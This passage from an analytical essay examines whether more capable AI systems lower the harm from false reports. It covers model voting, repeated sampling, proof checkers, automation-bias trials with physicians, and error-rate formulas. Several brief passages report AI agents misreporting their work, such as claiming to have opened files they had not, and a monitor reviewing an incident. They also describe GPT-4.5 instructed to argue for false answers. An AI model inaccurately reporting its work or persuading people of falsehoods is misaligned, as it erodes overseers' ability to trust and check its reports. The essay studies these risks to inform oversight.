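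One of the methods, "surprisingly popular" voting, can sometimes correct a crowd's misconception. Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The few who know that it is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong. "No, it isn't Philadelphia" therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicted, and the method picks it. This works only if some voters know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time. That sample is small and unusually hard for models, since the exam's makers chose questions that leading models had failed.

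Shared knowledge explains only part of the models' agreement. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models tended to choose the same letter, with correlations of up to 0.35. People who see several systems agree may take this as independent confirmation when the agreement partly reflects a shared habit.

Voting does help in some cases. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-20B, was right on 74% of a set of factual questions when it answered once and on 80% when the researchers took the majority of its 25 answers, though with only 100 questions the gain is uncertain. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between independently trained models can be a good way to choose answers to reasoning problems, as long as their errors are not strongly correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),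 the errors were strongly correlated. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though weaker models in the vote probably explain part of that difference. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer.

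A second model that reviews the first model's work, instead of answering the question separately, has the further disadvantage of seeing a plausible solution. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, reviewing agents were overconfident about finished code even when a different model had written it.

### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question exposes only errors that vary between answers. Suppose an operator asks an agent ten times whether a backup is complete. If the agent says yes six times and no four times, the operator knows something is wrong. If the agent misreads the log the same way every time, it will wrongly say yes all ten times.

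Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error by asking models each question at least 30 times. They split the total into

error = bias² + variance,

where *bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ from one another. They call variance as a share of total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

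Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* but does not change the bias. If bias contributes 0.04 to the error and variance contributes 0.06, averaging ten answers reduces the total from 0.10 to 0.046, and no number of answers will bring it below 0.04. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions.

The mix of consistent and inconsistent errors depends on the task. In every setting tested, including science questions and programming, errors were more inconsistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

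Model size had a less uniform effect. The researchers compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more consistent, so asking again would expose a smaller share of them. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were somewhat less consistent, though that trend was noisy. If this pattern holds for today's much stronger models, asking again will be most useful on hard tasks and least useful on the easy ones, where people are most likely to accept answers without checking.

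By the definition used here, errors a model makes consistently are false beliefs, while errors that vary from run to run are closer to guesses. Asking the same question again can expose the guesses, but not the false beliefs that make up the gap between sincere and accurate reports.

### Checks that do not depend on plausibility

The best reply to these worries is that capable systems also improve checking, and that some checks do not depend on how convincing an answer looks. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in enough detail for a simple program to test every step. The program rejects an invalid step no matter how persuasive it is or how much more the author knows than the reader. AI agents have recently solved major open problems with proofs written this way, including the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Chandra and colleagues note that some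 of the people who prompted AI solutions to open mathematical problems had no formal training in mathematics. Anyone can run a proof checker, including people like these who would have little hope of refereeing a difficult proof.

The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means, but this usually takes far less time than checking the proof.

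Tests do something similar for programs, and records do it for an agent's account of its work. Smyth and colleagues checked the session's record instead of the report, so they could tell that agents had not opened all the files. Ignoring the agent's account can even help, as it did when Anthropic's monitor reviewed the Mythos 5 incident without seeing the model's reasoning.

Capable models can also help people judge other models' answers. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim in the explanations of three small models and mark the doubtful ones. Raters were then better at judging the answers on both sets of factual questions. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style, or making them sound less certain, did not consistently help, because neither change added information. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more capable than the models it checked, and there is no stronger model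 to check the most capable one.

Even so, a system can sometimes correct experts in their own subject. With web access and other tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*. Its initial score was lower, but when the researchers rechecked several answers they had marked wrong, they and the experts who had supplied the problems found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra had answered each of these problems correctly.

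Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct here than it would be on yes-or-no questions, because most of the answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess. Two people or systems that independently reach the same number are very unlikely both to be wrong. The experts and Astra were not fully independent, however, since some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. Comparing answers would also miss any mistake that an expert and Astra shared, because their answers would match and nobody would have a reason to look again.

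### What a machine can check

How much these methods help depends on what a report claims.

| Claim | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "This theorem is true" | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| "This program sorts any list" | Tests on many lists | Lists that nobody tried, unless there is also a proof |
| "I opened all 40 files" | The record of the session | Whether the agent understood what it read |
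| "The backup is complete" | Comparing the copy with the original | Whether the company can restore it |
| "The old server is safe to wipe" | A search for programs that still use it | Uses that nobody thought to look for |
| "The merger will pay off" | None before the decision | Almost everything that matters |

More capable systems can extend these checks, such as by writing thousands of tests or turning an ordinary proof into a formal one. But a check is weaker when the system that did the work also designs the check. If an agent reads a price of 1,000 as dollars when it is in cents, it may write a program that makes this mistake and a test that expects it, so the program will pass. Someone has to get the correct unit from a source outside the agent, such as the customer's contract.

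Better checking also changes where the undetected errors are. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, a machine can check 800 of them, and 2% of the reports in each group are false. Automatic checks catch 15 of the 16 errors in the 800, while reviewers catch 1 of the 4 errors in the other 200. Only four errors get through, but three of them are in the reports that no machine could check. If those 200 reports include the advice about the merger and the server, they probably account for most of the expected loss.

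## Whether people rely more on capable systems, and the net effect on harm

When no machine can check a report, a person must decide whether to check it or act on it as it stands. *Deference* means acting on a system's report without checking it independently. Premise 5 is that people do not come to rely on reports faster than the reports improve.

### Justified reliance and automation bias

Deference is often reasonable. An operator who has restored 500 of an agent's backups and found 499 of them complete has good grounds for accepting the next report unchecked, at least if little depends on it. But if the operator ignores a "disk full" warning and wipes the old server because the agent wrote that the backup was complete, that is *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, defines it as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while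 disregarding contradictory information.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The operator who ignores the warning makes an error of commission, while one who never looks at the screen because the agent raised no alarm makes an error of omission.

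Someone who sensibly trusts a reliable source will still be wrong when the source is wrong. If people in an experiment do worse after bad advice, that therefore doesn't show they were biased unless we also know what evidence they had and how reliable they had reason to think the adviser was.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average diagnostic score of 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. If the three altered cases account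 for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower on average. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the model.

The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much the errors worsened the physicians' performance but not whether they would have done better alone. It also does not show how many of them noticed evidence against the advice and ignored it.

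*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the evidence was easier to see. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

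Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded 46 physicians' answers to dermatology questions before and after they saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The most informative cases are those in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both.

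| Who was right at first | Cases | Physician changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Only the physician | 48 | 17 (35%) |

The physicians were much more likely to accept good advice than bad. When the advice was bad, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. They seem to have been misled by evidence rather than to have ignored it. The comparison is small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

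Other professionals were harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 cases (7%), and good advice led them to correct a mistake in 29, so on this count the advice did slightly more harm than good. The balance was much better with a more accurate system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists were misled into adopting its error in only 12, or 0.2% of the total.

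*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial of a chatbot that helped refer patients to specialists. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, and found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and those who did not. That is reassuring about automation bias, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored good assessments.

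### Whether reliance follows accuracy

Premise 5 concerns how reliance changes as systems improve, so the most relevant experiments vary the system's accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The students then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, which the student had been unsure about, it always disagreed with the student. In one experiment the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in another they did not. The table shows how often they accepted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

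| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. A third experiment assigned feedback at random and repeated this result on a harder test, in which the assistant argued against the correct answer the student was most confident about. With feedback, students gave in to the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

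The consequences for premise 5 are mixed. Students trusted the assistant from the start and lost trust only when they saw it make mistakes. If people already accept nearly everything a system tells them, their reliance can hardly grow, so fewer errors from the system will mean fewer errors that people act on. But people who get feedback may become less critical of a system that performs well. In the first experiment, after four correct answers in a row, the assistant persuaded students of a false answer 96% of the time. GPT-4.5 was following instructions to deceive. An honest system would not do that, but it may argue just as confidently when it is mistaken.

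A better record can also increase reliance by less than the improvement justifies. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool that failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of its attempts to draw diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. At the failure rate they had seen, using it was worth $0.45 to those who saw the fewest errors and $0.25 to those who saw the most, but their average bids were $0.27 and $0.21. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected worse results than those they had seen.

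The best-known evidence that better AI makes people careless comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability. Some used an AI system that was right 75% of the time, others used one that was right 85% of the time, and all of them knew how accurate their system was. Those with the better system followed its advice more often, spent less time on each application and made slightly worse decisions.

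His explanation does not require people to be irrational. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort worth 0.05. A recruiter whose AI leaves a 20% chance of error should check, because checking yields 0.95 and skipping it yields 0.80 on average. That recruiter will make no mistakes. If a better AI leaves only a 4% chance of error, the recruiter should skip the check, because skipping it yields 0.96 on average, and will be wrong 4% of the time. The better AI has led to more mistakes, but the recruiter is still better off because the saved effort is worth more than the lost accuracy. If the mistakes harm the applicants instead of the recruiter, the recruiter may check too little.

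The fall in accuracy is less certain than the fall in effort. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and even then barely. Collins also points out that recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the stronger system would have been right 85% of the time, which suggests that they deferred to it too little.

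Two laboratory studies of simpler aids also seem to conflict. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to classify shapes with an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. Wrong suggestions made the students less accurate only when they came from the more reliable aid. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with aids of varying reliability. Their results fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable, because they did not rely on it enough. Both findings can be true because, as a system improves, people may rely on it more, and so suffer more from each of its errors, yet still rely on it too little to maximize their overall accuracy.

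Interviews with people who use AI agents suggest that, outside the laboratory, users check a system's work less when it does well and more after they notice a mistake. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking the system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing well. Another started verifying again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Users of a system that rarely makes obvious mistakes get fewer such reminders to check its work.

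### Persuasive, well-meaning and mistaken

People never get feedback on whether some answers are right. Suppose they ask an advanced AI system how much weight to give the interests of animals, or of people who will live thousands of years from now. No experiment can settle these questions, so developers might train the system on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments. This would reward arguments that convince philosophers, even if the arguments are wrong. The system could then sincerely believe a mistaken theory and argue for it better than anyone can argue against it. If people wrote the theory into their laws, or into the values of later AI systems, the mistake could last indefinitely. This could happen even if the system never lied and had no bad aims.

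Experiments on factual questions give the worry some support. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant talked students out of a confident, correct answer 42% of the time through conversation, but only 17% of the time when it just stated its own answer. Most of the effect therefore came from the conversation rather than the assistant's authority. On the first question they discussed, which they felt sure about, the assistant changed students' minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they were unsure about, as many people are about moral philosophy, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

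Developers could try to train systems to be persuasive only when they are right, by penalising them for convincing people of claims known to be false. This is possible only where the answers are known, and a habit learned on physics questions may not carry over to ethics. People could also ask several systems to argue opposite sides, which would help unless the systems made the same mistake.

This worry is a better reason to delay irreversible decisions than to ignore persuasive moral advice. A delay gives people time to find any flaw in the argument. In a society that accepted slavery, people could have dismissed a system's powerful argument against it by saying that there was no agreed test for moral claims. The system would still have been right, and rejecting its argument would also have been a lasting mistake.

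### The cost of refusing good advice

Delay in using capable AI and distrust of it also cause deaths and cost money, most obviously in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. It did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which physicians diagnosed better with AI, but still no better than the AI alone.

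In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it. Its examples include baggage screening, face matching and lung scans. In the lung scan study, radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system 80%. At those rates, a hospital that ignored the system would get 200 more diagnoses wrong in every 1,000 than one that followed it. The article suggests that people override accurate systems partly because they feel responsible for the decision and want to contribute to it.

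In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians also made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected it, and gave up a right answer because of CORA's mistake in 17 cases. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI help. When they had been right, wrong AI answers misled them only 1.7% of the time.

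As errors become rarer, reviewers object to more correct reports for each error they catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted, but also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 reports, reviewers with the same rates would catch about 4 of the errors and object to 99 correct reports. This does no harm if an objection only leads to a second check. But if reviewers replace every report they object to with their own judgement, they could easily introduce more errors than they remove.

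### The undetected error rate

The evidence about errors, checking and deference fits into one formula. Let *e* be the share of reports that are false, *r* the share of reports that someone reviews and *c* the share of errors that a review catches. Reviewers then catch a share *rc* of all the errors, so

undetected error rate = *e*(1 − *rc*).

This assumes that false reports are as likely to get a review as true ones. If reviewers are good at choosing suspicious reports, *r* should be the share of false reports they review. The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

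| System and review | *e* | *r* | *c* | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, careful review of everything | 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Much better system, weak review | 1% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.94% |
| Somewhat better system, weak review | 5% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.7% |

In the second row, people review a fifth as many reports and catch a much smaller share of the errors in them, as they might if the remaining errors were subtler. The rate of undetected errors still falls by more than half. In the third row, the system makes half as many errors as the original one, but more than twice as many go undetected.

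The undetected rate can never exceed *e*, because *r* and *c* are never negative. So once a system's error rate is below the old undetected rate (2% here), the average report is safer than before even if nobody reviews anything. Between 2% and 10%, the outcome depends on how far review has weakened. With the weak review in the table, the system is an improvement only if its error rate is below about 2.1%.

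Dell'Acqua's model is consistent with this result. His recruiters could go from no mistakes to 4% only because their checking had been perfect, which left no mistakes for a better system to prevent. Real checking is rarely that good. The experts in *EduPanel* missed 56% of the planted errors even though checking was their whole task. If their work is typical, a system that made half as many errors would be safer without review than the original system with it.

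Premise 5 is therefore not strictly necessary if the only concern is the average report. Reliance can grow quickly without causing net harm, as long as the system's error rate falls below the rate at which errors used to get past reviewers.

### Total harm

People also use better systems more, and for more important things. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a whole task to its coding agent rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. If *N* is the number of reports and *s* the average cost of acting on a false one, then

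total harm = *N* × *s* × *e*(1 − *rc*).

Suppose the weak system in the table produces 1,000 reports, and each undetected error does one unit of harm. Twenty errors go undetected, so the total harm is 20 units. The much better system produces five times as many reports, and the stakes of each are four times as high. Of its 5,000 reports, 47 are false and undetected, and at four units each they do 188 units of harm. That is 9.4 times as much as the weak system does, even though each report is less than half as likely to mislead. At this error rate and level of review, total harm rises whenever the number of reports multiplied by the stakes grows by more than a factor of about 2.1.

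People may still have been right to use the system more, even though harm increased. Five times as many reports presumably do more good as well, and a company that gains 1,000 units from the extra work may accept another 168 units of harm. But it also matters who bears the harm and whether anyone can repair it. If customers lose their only medical records, the company's extra revenue doesn't compensate them.

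### When errors cluster in high-stakes cases

The formula for total harm treats errors as equally likely in important and unimportant reports. If they are not, each kind of report *i* needs its own values:

total harm = Σ *Nᵢsᵢeᵢ*(1 − *rᵢcᵢ*).

Suppose 950 of 1,000 reports are routine and 50 are critical. An error causes 1 unit of harm in a routine report and 100 units in a critical one. Ten reports are false. If the errors are spread evenly, an average of 0.5 fall in critical reports, and the expected harm before any review is 59.5 units. If five of the ten errors fall in critical reports, the harm is 505 units, about 8.5 times as much, although the error rate is still 1%.

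Clustering also makes the general result less reassuring, because the error rate has to fall below the old undetected rate for critical reports too. In this example, 5 of the 50 critical reports are false, the same 10% error rate the weak system had overall. If careful reviewers used to miss errors in 2% of critical reports and weak review now misses them in 9.4%, a critical report is almost five times as likely to contain an undetected error, even though the average report has become safer.

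The remedy is to choose carefully which reports to review. Checking a random fifth of all 1,000 reports and catching 30% of the errors in them reduces the expected harm from 505 to about 475 units. Checking just the 50 critical reports carefully enough to catch 80% of their errors reduces it to 105, with a quarter as many reviews. A system can help by showing which of its answers are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other, presumably because the second system made it easier to tell which cases needed human review.

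Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said they already adjusted their checking to the stakes and accepted low-stakes output more readily, although they checked less when short of time. But checking high-stakes output more closely may not be enough. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about 23 kinds of failure, and the kinds users rated as more severe were also those they considered harder to notice. These ratings are perceptions, not measured catch rates. If they are accurate, *c* is lowest where *s* is highest, and reviewers would need outside evidence, such as a trial restoration of the backup, to catch anything like 80% of the critical errors.
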